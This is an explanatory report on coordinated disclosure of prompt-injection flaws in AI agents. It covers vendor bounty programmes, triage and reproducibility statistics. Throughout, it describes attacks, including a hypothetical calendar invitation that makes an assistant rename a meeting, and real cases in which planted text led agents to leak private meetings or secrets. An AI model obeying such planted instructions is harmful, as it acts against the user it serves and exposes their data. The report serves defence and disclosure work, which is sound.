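# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for new prompt-injection patterns against AI agents

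## How prompt injection and coordinated disclosure work

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker writes instructions into text that the software will pass to the model, and the model follows them as though they came from the software's developer or user. The term dates from 2022. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a much older practice in which someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the product's maker, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the finding. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed such reports between researchers and companies since 1988. Researchers who find new kinds of prompt injection now use the same procedure, although it was developed for ordinary software.

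### Agents, harnesses and a missing boundary

Prompt injection does the most damage in AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can read data and take actions for a user. The model alone only takes in text and puts out text, and it cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies those abilities. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four components: a loop that alternates between the model's output and the results of its actions, an interface to tools, a mechanism that selects what text goes into the model's limited context window, and controls such as limits and checks.

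The harness sends the model the user's request along with any relevant documents. The model's reply may include a tool call, which is a line in a set format that, for example, requests a file or sends a message. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the task is complete. Two controls limit the damage a bad call can do. A sandbox sets a hard limit on what the agent's code can access, and permissions determine which actions within that limit need the user's approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the two because they fail independently. For example, a working sandbox won't stop an agent from sending a harmful email if the agent has permission to email anyone.

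In a hypothetical attack, a stranger sends a meeting invitation to someone whose AI office assistant can read and edit their calendar. The description contains an ordinary agenda, followed by an instruction for any AI assistant processing it to rename the user's Friday meeting "Bring cake". Nothing happens until Thursday, when the user asks the assistant what is on tomorrow. The harness fetches Friday's entries, including the stranger's instruction, and puts them in the same block of text as the user's question. The model summarizes the day and also produces a tool call to rename the meeting. The harness runs the call because the assistant has permission to edit the calendar. The user reads an accurate summary and doesn't discover the change until Friday.

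The security firm Miggo used this route against Google's Gemini, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). When the user asked an innocent question about their schedule, the planted text led Gemini to copy a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many corporate set-ups. Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it privately.

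*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a language model can follow an attacker's instructions by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can never run the input. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token, whoever wrote the earlier ones.

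Developers label the parts of that sequence with special markers, or role tags, which show what came from the user, from a tool and from the model's own reasoning. Training teaches the model to give tool output no authority, but the labels work badly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical neutral text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only from the tags. They then put an entire conversation about gardening inside user tags. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so style had overridden the tags. The measure also predicted how often attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

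A model does not obey every planted sentence. In one of the same team's tests on OpenAI models from 2025, plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. So models tend to separate instructions from data, but an attacker who finds the right style can defeat that tendency. David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges on their behalf. People disagree about whether this weakness is permanent, and the answer affects what a vendor can promise as a fix.

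### Indirect injection and jailbreaks

The calendar case is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads and never interacts with the agent directly. In a jailbreak, the user types something that gets the model to break its maker's rules, for instance to produce text it should refuse. Both exploit the same weakness in the model, but the jailbreaker gets what they asked for, while the calendar's owner asked for a summary and had their calendar edited by a stranger. The injection resembles a conventional security breach because someone has gained access that the owner never granted.

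Vendors' programmes follow this distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking more often than not. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 48 of the policies mention AI vulnerabilities. Of those 48, 71% put prompt injection in scope and 27% include jailbreaking. A vendor may therefore reject a valid report because the finder called an indirect injection a "jailbreak".

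### Four levels at which to describe a finding

A researcher who works out the cake trick could report several different things, and each calls for a different response.

| Level | In the calendar example | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload: the exact text of one attack | The particular sentence about the cake | A filter for that wording |
| Pattern: the reusable method behind many payloads | Instructions in the description of an outsider's invitation, dormant until the user asks about the schedule | Training or detection that covers any wording sent by this route |
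| Product flaw: a specific design or code error that lets the instruction cause harm | The harness runs calendar edits without confirmation while a stranger's text is in the model's window | A change to this product, such as a confirmation step |
| General weakness of language models | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | No complete remedy so far |

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a payload endlessly. The cake request, for example, would still work in Portuguese. Counting payloads can also mislead defenders. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Ye and colleagues suggest why patterns matter more than payloads. A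 model can resist an injection because it recognises the text as only tool output, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. They argue that current defences rely on resemblance, which fails against a new pattern.

Whether a prompt-injection pattern becomes a product flaw depends largely on the harness around the model. Elad Meged of the security firm Novee attacked coding agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and places the actual vulnerabilities in the harness. A harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Each decision was defensible alone, but together they leaked secrets. The same pattern would have achieved nothing in a product that held its output for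 review.

Security catalogues already separate the two lowest rows of the table. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities. Its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers products whose prompts leave the model unable to distinguish a developer's directions from outside input, although indirect injection may belong under a different heading, according to a note in the entry. A vulnerability, by contrast, is always in a product that someone ships. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". The cake trick in one named assistant could meet that definition, but a general report that language models confuse instructions with data could not, and it is hard to see who would receive it.

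### The ordinary disclosure process

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the procedure in ISO/IEC 29147. The October 2018 edition (ISO, 2018) is still current, though due for revision. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) covers the same ground more informally. It reduces the process to two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

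A security researcher who receives the cake invitation and works out what happened is called the finder. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, but one person often does both jobs. ISO (2020) defines the vendor as whoever is responsible for remediating the vulnerability, which here is the company behind the calendar assistant.

The finder sends the vendor's security contact a private report that gives the product, the version, the steps to reproduce the problem and some evidence of harm. ISO requires a vendor's disclosure policy to state a preferred means of contact, but a timeline is optional, so a policy can meet the standard without setting a deadline. The vendor then acknowledges the report and starts tracking it.

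Next, the vendor's staff triage the report by checking that it is accurate and deciding how urgently to act. In this case, they check it by sending themselves an invitation and seeing whether cake appears. To judge urgency, they usually use CVSS, a standard severity score from 0 to 10. One of Meged's findings, in Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, was published as part of an advisory rated 10.

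The vendor then develops and tests a fix, and the finder may confirm that it works. ISO's term for the fix is remediation, which it defines as any change that removes or mitigates the vulnerability. A confirmation box before calendar edits would qualify, even if the model still produced the unwanted tool call every time. When the fix is ready, the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions, the impact and the remedy, and usually credits the finder. The finder may also publish an account. The vendor of a hosted assistant can install the fix for everyone at once, but a harness on customers' own machines stays vulnerable until each customer updates.

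People who know about a vulnerability usually keep it secret under an embargo until it is published. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes an embargo as an informal agreement, without the legal force of a confidentiality contract, that should last from a few days to a few months and have an exact end date. Any participant may leave at any time. An embargo is more likely to fail the more people it involves and the longer it lasts, which is a problem for a pattern that affects twenty products. A bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, often has stricter terms. A finder who publishes early may lose the reward or, in some programmes, the vendor's promise not to take legal action.

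When a flaw affects several vendors, or a vendor does not answer, the finder can bring in a coordinator, a third party that finds the right contacts and keeps everyone to a common schedule. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, receives reports through its VINCE platform. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, says a dedicated AI security team helps review reports of AI flaws and arrange disclosure.

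All these parties need a common name for the flaw. A CVE ID is the standard public identifier for one vulnerability, and a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation authorised to assign them. Many CNAs are vendors, and the CNA whose remit best fits the product gets the first opportunity to assign an ID, so the company responsible for a flaw often decides first whether to assign one. In November 2026, for example, a CNA published a record for the open-source project DeepSeek-Reasonix. The record traces the flaw to a single function and lists every release up to 2.52.0 as affected and version 2.53.0 as the fix. The flaw's severity score was 5.3 on the newest version of CVSS and 6.3 on the previous one.

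### What the process takes for granted

That record is tidy because the flaw met four assumptions of ordinary disclosure: one owner, unchanging versions, repeatable behaviour and a lasting fix. Each assumption is less likely to hold for AI agents.

An agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and tools from several more, so a flaw may not belong to any one company. CERT/CC faced an extreme case with a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of machine learning. It had no obvious vendor to contact.

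It is hard to tell which version of a model a report describes, because the same model reaches users in many forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. They add that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

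Behaviour varies from one run to the next, so a vendor who tries the cake invitation once and sees nothing has learned little.

Many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no lasting fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), and a repair to the harness may only move the problem. Anthropic patched each of Meged's findings and paid him for them, and he learned from each patch where to look next. By the final round, he was recovering secrets through a channel that no earlier fix had closed. CERT/CC's coordinators concede in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean.

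## Who finds new attack patterns and where they can report them

### The finders and what they gain

A published finding can bring customers as well as credit to security firms such as Miggo and Novee. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, publishes flaws through blog posts, conference talks, interviews and media announcements, and its disclosure policy page ends with an invitation to book a product demo. A firm with this commercial interest wants a date after which it can discuss its findings publicly, though the interest doesn't make the findings less real.

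Zenity sets its own deadline for every vendor, 90 days from the first report. It may publish when that time ends or when a fix comes out, whichever is earlier, but it will discuss an extension. It won't use a reporting channel that binds it to confidentiality. When it publishes, it is willing to include the vendor's comment, even if the vendor denies that the finding is a vulnerability.

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is harder to follow because it gives two deadlines. It opens with 90 days, but in the timeline further down Mindgard publishes 30 days after its first report, with extensions of up to 30 days for vendors who show progress. Mindgard may intend the shorter period only for vendors who never answer, but the wording does not limit it to them. A vendor who hears from Mindgard should ask which deadline applies.

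University researchers need to publish, and a paper on a new attack pattern has to explain the method. They can still publish if a vendor doesn't respond, so silence hurts them less than a veto would. Silence is fairly common. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and Anderson reported that an imperceptible change in text encoding could be used to attack several commercial language systems. The two got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

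Finders who work alone depend more on bounties and named credit. OpenAI credits reporters on request, by name or alias, in its advisories and on its page of CVE IDs. Bounties can be small. Aonan Guan received $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub for showing that outsiders could hijack their agents and steal secrets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. For a researcher looking for work, a public write-up may well be more valuable than a bounty of that size.

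Vendors also organise contests. Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Only participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event could earn the rewards, which ranged from $250 to $30,000. Microsoft's terms for a live hacking event also list prompt injection among the categories that earned a bonus. Participants get money, a leaderboard and explicit permission to attack, and the vendor gets a month of concentrated testing when it chooses. Someone who found an injection through Outlook that April might still have received an award, but only under Microsoft's general policy.

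Other organised testing concerns jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work for any request. Neither is an obvious place to report the cake invitation.

Reports from all these people now arrive alongside many weak ones. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes a sharp rise in submissions that show no real security impact, as AI tools have made security research easier to enter. Some programmes elsewhere have shut down. GitHub still welcomes AI-assisted research, but it wants a working demonstration and considers a report incomplete if it only describes what an attacker "could" do. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports written by an AI or an automated scanner.

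### How many vendors accept such reports

Piao, Li and Woods's survey is the most complete account of where a finder can report. The team sampled companies from nine product categories listed by Gartner, a market-research company, including model providers, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They included only companies that built products with substantial AI capabilities, which excluded those that had just added a chatbot to their website.

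For each company, the researchers looked for a way to report a flaw. They checked security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts, as well as the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, search results and the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents and divided each into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, extending a scheme from earlier research.

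They then took the policies of the 48 vendors that mention AI flaws and split the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 of these by theme, and their agreement was high, at 0.816, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them coded the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI-related terms between 2018 and August 2025.

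Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no disclosure channel. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 (8%) offered little more than a contact address. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms.

The 48 vendors that mention AI flaws make up 18% of the sample. Only 14 of them name prompt injection; 10 put it in scope and 4 exclude it, which gives the 71% acceptance rate. The 27% rate for jailbreaks is based on 3 of 11 vendors. If three of the vendors that accept prompt injection excluded it instead, its acceptance rate would fall to half. About 4% of all vendors in the sample list prompt injection as something they accept.

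Finders can often improve a report's chances by describing the attack's result. Unauthorised data access was in scope in all nine mentions, and authorisation failures were in scope in all eight. Someone reporting the cake trick should therefore call it "an outsider can edit a user's calendar" and explain the prompt injection later in the report. Eight vendors excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason, and seven because they considered the supposed attack to be the model's expected behaviour.

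Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, which they call proactive, silent and restrictive.

| Profile | Group | Vendors | Treatment of AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive, 46 vendors (17%) | Active supporters | 9 | Encourage AI reports and explain what qualifies; examples are Google, Microsoft and Anthropic |
| | Integrationists | 29 | Add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists, with little explanation; examples are Amazon, Apple and Nvidia |
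| | Back channel | 8 | Offer a separate form or address but no reward; examples are OpenAI and GitHub |
| Silent, 115 vendors (44%) | Own policy | 66 | Do not mention AI flaws |
| | Policy on a bounty platform | 49 | Do not mention AI flaws, although the platform's form has a category for them |
| Restrictive, 103 vendors (39%) | No channel | 96 | Provide nowhere to report |
| | Explicit exclusion | 7 | Refuse AI reports; examples are Tripadvisor and Nubank |

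The boundaries between the study's categories are a little loose. The 46 proactive vendors and the 7 that refuse AI reports add up to 53, more than the 48 reported to mention AI. The study also lists Asana as accepting reports of "prompt injection" in 2020, which is puzzling because the term came into use two years later.

A bigger limitation is that the study measures what vendors wrote, and vendors can behave better than their policies. Cursor, the AI code editor company, was among the silent vendors, yet it had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its agent. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI and GitHub are in the back-channel group, but both now offer rewards for some prompt-injection reports.

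Vendors that pay for reports of AI flaws usually use the same reward scale as for conventional flaws. The team found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, and 20 of them did this. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less.

### What the main programmes accept

OpenAI runs two bug bounty programmes. It launched the Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities, and its staff can move reports between this and the older Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the new programme's maximum reward as $7,500. An older version of OpenAI's terms for the security programme capped rewards at $20,000, but that figure may be out of date.

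Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, and SecurityWeek reported its rewards by product tier. Google's approach to publication goes back at least to its 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* in April 2026, and Anthropic's current policy dates from May 2026. GitHub has a page of terms for its Copilot products, and its *Rules of Engagement* covers publication and legal protection.

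| Programme | Agent products | Injection outcomes accepted | Main exclusions | Rewards | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | ChatGPT Agent, Atlas browser, Codex, Operator, Connectors | An attacker's text reliably makes a victim's agent do harm or leak sensitive data | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | Up to $7,500 | Same rules as the security programme |
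| OpenAI, security (older terms) | Services within the programme's scope | Only those with a directly verifiable security impact on such a service | Jailbreaks; hallucinations; code that runs inside the sandbox | $200 to $6,500 for most flaws, up to $20,000 | Confidential until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| Google | AI features in Google products, in three tiers | Changes to a victim's account or data; theft of sensitive data | Jailbreaks, as of 2024 | Up to $20,000 for changes and $15,000 for data theft | Reasonable notice and time for a fix |
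| Microsoft | Copilot on the web, in Edge and Windows, in mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram | Those with a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Leaks of the system prompt; hallucinated code execution; patterns already under broad mitigation | $250 to $30,000 | Microsoft's general terms for coordinated disclosure |
| Anthropic | Claude Code and some GitHub Actions, among other software | No specific list; the programme covers flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks; harmful content; hallucinations | $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for reports that lead to a documentation change | No disclosure, even of the flaw's existence, before written confirmation |
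| GitHub | Copilot, Copilot CLI, Copilot coding agent | Extra privileges; data exposed across customers or repositories; actions without required confirmation | Merely influencing output; steering an agent within its assigned repository | Set by severity; merchandise for low-risk fixes | GitHub asks finders to wait for a public fix |

Most of these vendors want reports to show harm to someone other than the attacker. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Getting an assistant to recite a strange sentence earns no reward. OpenAI's safety programme also requires the attack to work at least half the time.

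Microsoft's rewards depend on the kind of harm as well as its severity. Code injection can earn $30,000 and information disclosure $12,000, but "inference manipulation", which sounds closest to plain prompt injection, earns at most $8,000. This gives finders who can carry an attack through to its worst consequence a financial reason to do so. Anthropic, however, allows only as much exploitation as is needed to prove the flaw.

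GitHub sets a different boundary from the others, treating prompt injection through content that a user "chose to feed to an AI tool" as the user's responsibility, along with cloning a malicious repository. This position is defensible because GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all, and its coding agent submits changes for human review before they take effect.

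But an agent often chooses what to read. The calendar's owner asked about Friday and never chose to trust the stranger's invitation. GitHub mentions "invisible" prompt injection in its terms, so it knows that attackers can hide instructions from human readers. It pays when one of its controls fails, for example when the agent acts without a required confirmation. In that case, the finder needs to show the missing confirmation as well as the planted text.

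Under these terms, a finder is much more likely to be paid for a product flaw than for a pattern. Microsoft may decline to pay for a pattern if it is already working on a broad mitigation, even if the finder couldn't have known about that work. Anthropic expects to close many reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because a larger repair is under way. It also pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A finder may therefore earn more by reporting the flaw a new pattern exposes in each product than by explaining the pattern once.

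Finding the right programme can take several attempts. GitHub refers flaws in Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, and Microsoft's Copilot programme refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Each referral makes sense, but a finder outside these companies may not know whether the model or the harness caused a failure. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies building on someone else's model should either forward such reports or say which model they use and where to report problems with it.

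### Who decides when to publish

Google sums up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Finders must give it time to fix a bug before it will pay, but it does not try to control what they publish, and its staff comment on drafts that finders share. GitHub is similarly lenient about content, though it may pay before a fix is ready and then ask the finder to delay the article.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep more control over timing. Anthropic's policy supports a finder's right to publish, but forbids telling the public or a third party that the flaw exists until the company confirms in writing. Under its older security terms, OpenAI aimed to authorise release within 90 days but did not guarantee it. In 2023, Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, told TechTarget journalist Culafi that OpenAI's nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted" and that the best researchers would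 not sign away their right to speak for a payment that might never come. She argued that the public should still know about a flaw if the company chose not to fix it.

Vendors have a clear case for delaying publication when a fix is weeks away and customers are exposed. The case is weaker when the vendor has declined to fix the flaw, because there is no repair to wait for. A finder who wants a firm publication date may have to give up the bounty. Zenity's policy, read literally, bars the company from any programme with a confidentiality rule, so it would have to report to an ordinary security address instead.

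Anthropic lets finders report similar flaws to other organisations, which matters when a pattern works on several companies' agents. Finders still must not disclose the details of the flaw in Anthropic's own system.

### Safe harbour and other companies' systems

People who test someone else's software can get into legal trouble even if they mean well. A safe harbour clause is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. Someone who finds an AI flaw is therefore less likely to be protected if the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI.

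GitHub treats research within its rules as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It also waives claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around the technical protections on its products. OpenAI's older security terms extend safe harbour to research on model behaviour, including jailbreaks, even though the programme won't pay for them.

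Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but it alone decides who qualifies. The promise covers only research and disclosure that follow its policy, including its rule on when to publish.

Each promise binds only the company that makes it. Suppose one company makes a calendar assistant, a second runs the calendar, and a third runs a chat service where the assistant can post messages. To show that a planted invitation makes the assistant leak private meetings, the tester has to send the invitation through the second company's calendar and collect the leaked information from the third company's chat service. The assistant's vendor has agreed to the test, but the other two companies have not, and their terms may forbid it.

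GitHub tells researchers not to assume that its safe harbour covers a third party, and to ask first if in doubt. OpenAI's safety programme accepts flaws that involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, provided testers obey the terms of service of any third party involved. Someone testing an agent with a dozen connections could therefore have to read a dozen sets of terms before sending a test message.

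Anthropic and GitHub both limit testers to their own accounts, which avoids harming strangers. This does not remove the legal risk, because an account on a chat service still runs on the chat company's computers. Replacing the outside services with dummy versions on a private machine is legally safer, but the vendor may object that the real service would have blocked the attack.

Reports can also reach other companies. GitHub will share the substance of a finding with an affected third party only after it notifies the finder and the third party commits not to take legal action. It needs the finder's written permission to share their name or email address. Anthropic asks for broader rights to share report data with third parties as needed, but it also promises to protect the finder's identity unless the law requires otherwise.

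### Agents with nobody to receive a report

A large vendor's programme rarely covers what other people build on its platform. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* excludes most open-source projects and anything in a user's own repository. GitHub directs finders to the project's SECURITY.md file, where maintainers explain how to report flaws, or to the repository's owner. Microsoft's contest for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed or built insecurely. If an accounts department builds its own assistant and it follows instructions hidden in invoices, the finder has to report the flaw to that department, which probably has no disclosure policy.

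Some community projects are well staffed. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that GitHub calls the fastest-growing project in its history, has several maintainers who build and secure it. A small agent may have only one author, who wrote it over a weekend and no longer reads messages about it. Other people may have copied the code, and the author has no list of them.

Mindgard's procedure, for example, is to make at least three attempts to reach the responsible organisation, by several routes and over at least 30 days. It may then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help. If nobody acknowledges the report, Mindgard moves towards publication. Even a coordinator cannot make anyone repair an abandoned project. Publication then gives users a reason to stop using the agent, but it also describes to attackers a flaw that nobody is going to patch.

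If a small agent's author doesn't reply, the finder may still be able to report the flaw to another project. Small agents often borrow their harness or connectors from larger projects, and GitHub's general rule is that a flaw in a borrowed component should go to that component's maintainers. If the cake invitation works because of a shared calendar connector, the connector's maintainers can fix it for every project that installs the update. If the weekend author wrote the faulty code, the finder still depends on that author, who hasn't replied.

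## How a report is checked, reproduced and rated

When a vendor replies, its staff check that the report is within the programme's scope, reproduce the attack, search for duplicates, look for the cause, rate the severity and pass the report to whoever can fix the product. The order varies because it can be hard to recognise a duplicate before knowing the cause of the problem.

It makes sense to do the quickest checks first. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and submitted 200 reports in two days. Reviewers examined a report fully only if it passed quicker checks. They returned most reports at the first stage, most often because a report gave one example of a failure they already knew about, with no evidence that the model failed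 systematically.

For an agent, an early check is whether the attack crossed a boundary that the vendor means to enforce. GitHub considers it normal for its coding agent to read the code in its assigned repository or run the set-up steps there. A finder has to show that the agent reached something outside its assignment, such as a secret or a network resource. OpenAI also wants a flaw to have clear repair steps and will not reward "requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A report that only asks for a model that is harder to fool would fail that check.

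### Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes

If someone checking the cake invitation sent it ten times and the injection worked three times, the 30% success rate would fall short of the 50% that OpenAI requires in its safety programme. OpenAI's announcement gives no number of attempts for measuring this rate, so it is unclear whether ten are enough.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n attempts is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The chance that an attack passes the test is the sum of these probabilities over every k that is at least half of n.

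| True success rate | Passes a 10-attempt test | Passes a 50-attempt test | Succeeds at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never | 88% |
| 40% | 37% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

An attack that works 40% of the time should fail, but it passes more than a third of the short tests. Using fifty attempts cuts this to about one in ten, and also makes an attack that works 60% of the time less likely to fail. If a finder runs the short test three times and sends only the best result, even without meaning to mislead, the 40% attack has about a 75% chance of appearing to qualify. The DEF CON organisers prevented this kind of selection by recording every prompt and output. A vendor without such a system can ask for the finder's full log or run the test again.

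The last column shows the attacker's view. A 10% attack has almost no chance of meeting OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker who sends 20 invitations has an 88% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9^20). Invitations take little effort to send, and a failed one leaves only a meeting with a strange description. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the attack always works on one set-up in ten and never on the others, 20 invitations to the same person have only a 10% chance of success, while 20 sent to unrelated people still have an 88% chance.

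The threshold therefore screens out some real attacks along with flukes and cherry-picked screenshots. A vendor may still want a threshold, because it is hard to check a fix against an attack that rarely works. Suppose an attack succeeded half the time and then fails ten times in a row after a fix. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of those ten failures would be about one in 1,000. If the attack had succeeded only 10% of the time, a useless fix would pass the same check 35% of the time. To be equally confident, staff would have to send 66 invitations and see the attack fail every time. A sensible compromise would be to keep the threshold for payment but still investigate a rarer attack if it could do serious damage.

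The attack in a valid report can also stop working before anyone checks it, because the vendor of a hosted assistant can change its model or settings at any time. An invitation that worked six times in ten when the finder sent the report may do nothing three weeks later. The update may have removed the weakness, or the new model may ignore that particular wording but still be vulnerable to another. Staff can find out by running the original payload on the old version, if they kept it, and then trying new payloads on the current one. The finder usually has no access to the old version. It helps if the report records the date, the model and its mode, the product version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

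Vendors should give similar details when they fail to reproduce a finding, because a finder learns little from "could not reproduce" without the number of attempts and the version. According to The Next Web, GitHub first dismissed Aonan Guan's finding about Copilot as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", two reasons that seem to conflict. GitHub later paid him.

### When two payloads count as one finding

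Anyone with one working prompt injection can quickly write many variants, and no vendor wants to pay for them all. Reviewers at DEF CON introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 rewards for systematic failures. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied heavily on jailbreaks, but he went on to build more systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350 in rewards.

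A practical test is whether one repair would stop both attacks. The CVE Program similarly considers whether flaws can be fixed independently when deciding how many identifiers to assign. The English and Portuguese versions of the cake invitation would count as one finding, because a confirmation step before calendar edits would stop both. An invitation that makes the assistant post private meetings to a chat service would be a second finding, because that step wouldn't stop it. If the cake invitation also works on another company's assistant, each company has its own product flaw and needs its own report, although the pattern is the same.

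Whether a report counts as new depends on the repair the vendor has in mind. If the vendor plans to block particular phrases, each new wording looks like a new problem, but if it attributes the problem to language models confusing instructions with data, every prompt injection is a duplicate of the first one reported. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes a single pattern, found by Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, that worked on agents from three companies. Anthropic classified it as critical, while GitHub classified it as a known architectural limitation. A vendor that describes the cause this broadly should at least say which planned change will address the report, because otherwise "known" could mean that nobody intends to do anything.

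Finders also cannot see which flaws a vendor already has on its internal list. At a forum on July 30, Ken Williams of Broadcom complained that a vendor may discover a flaw itself and then receive the same finding from outside months later (CVE Program, 2026). The outside finder has done real work and has to trust the vendor that the report is a duplicate. McGregor and colleagues recommend a public list of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, which would give finders examples and save reviewers from repeating the same explanations. For prompt injection, such a list would have to leave out working payloads for flaws that haven't been fixed.

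### Tracing the cause and finding the right team

In the cake attack, the model's tool call varies randomly between attempts, but the harness always handles a given call the same way. Staff can test the harness without the model by giving it a ready-made call and checking whether it requires confirmation. If it never does, they have a product flaw they can reproduce every time, even though the complete attack works on three attempts in ten.

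A finder who can run the harness, for example because it is open source, can also run this test. It might not satisfy a vendor with a 50% rule, but it gives an engineer something definite to fix and retest. It also provides the evidence GitHub asks for that a confirmation is missing.

Sometimes the cause lies in how two components interact. OLMo had a separate guard model, WildGuard, to filter harmful requests. While processing the DEF CON reports, McGregor and colleagues found that the set-up was more permissive than they expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, so users could still persuade OLMo to comply. Participants couldn't see this setting, so a report that blamed the model would have been reasonable but partly wrong.

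Once staff know the cause, they have to find the team that owns it, which may be the model, harness or product team. Deana O'Meara of Nvidia told the CVE forum that finding the right product or engineering team becomes difficult when many reports arrive.

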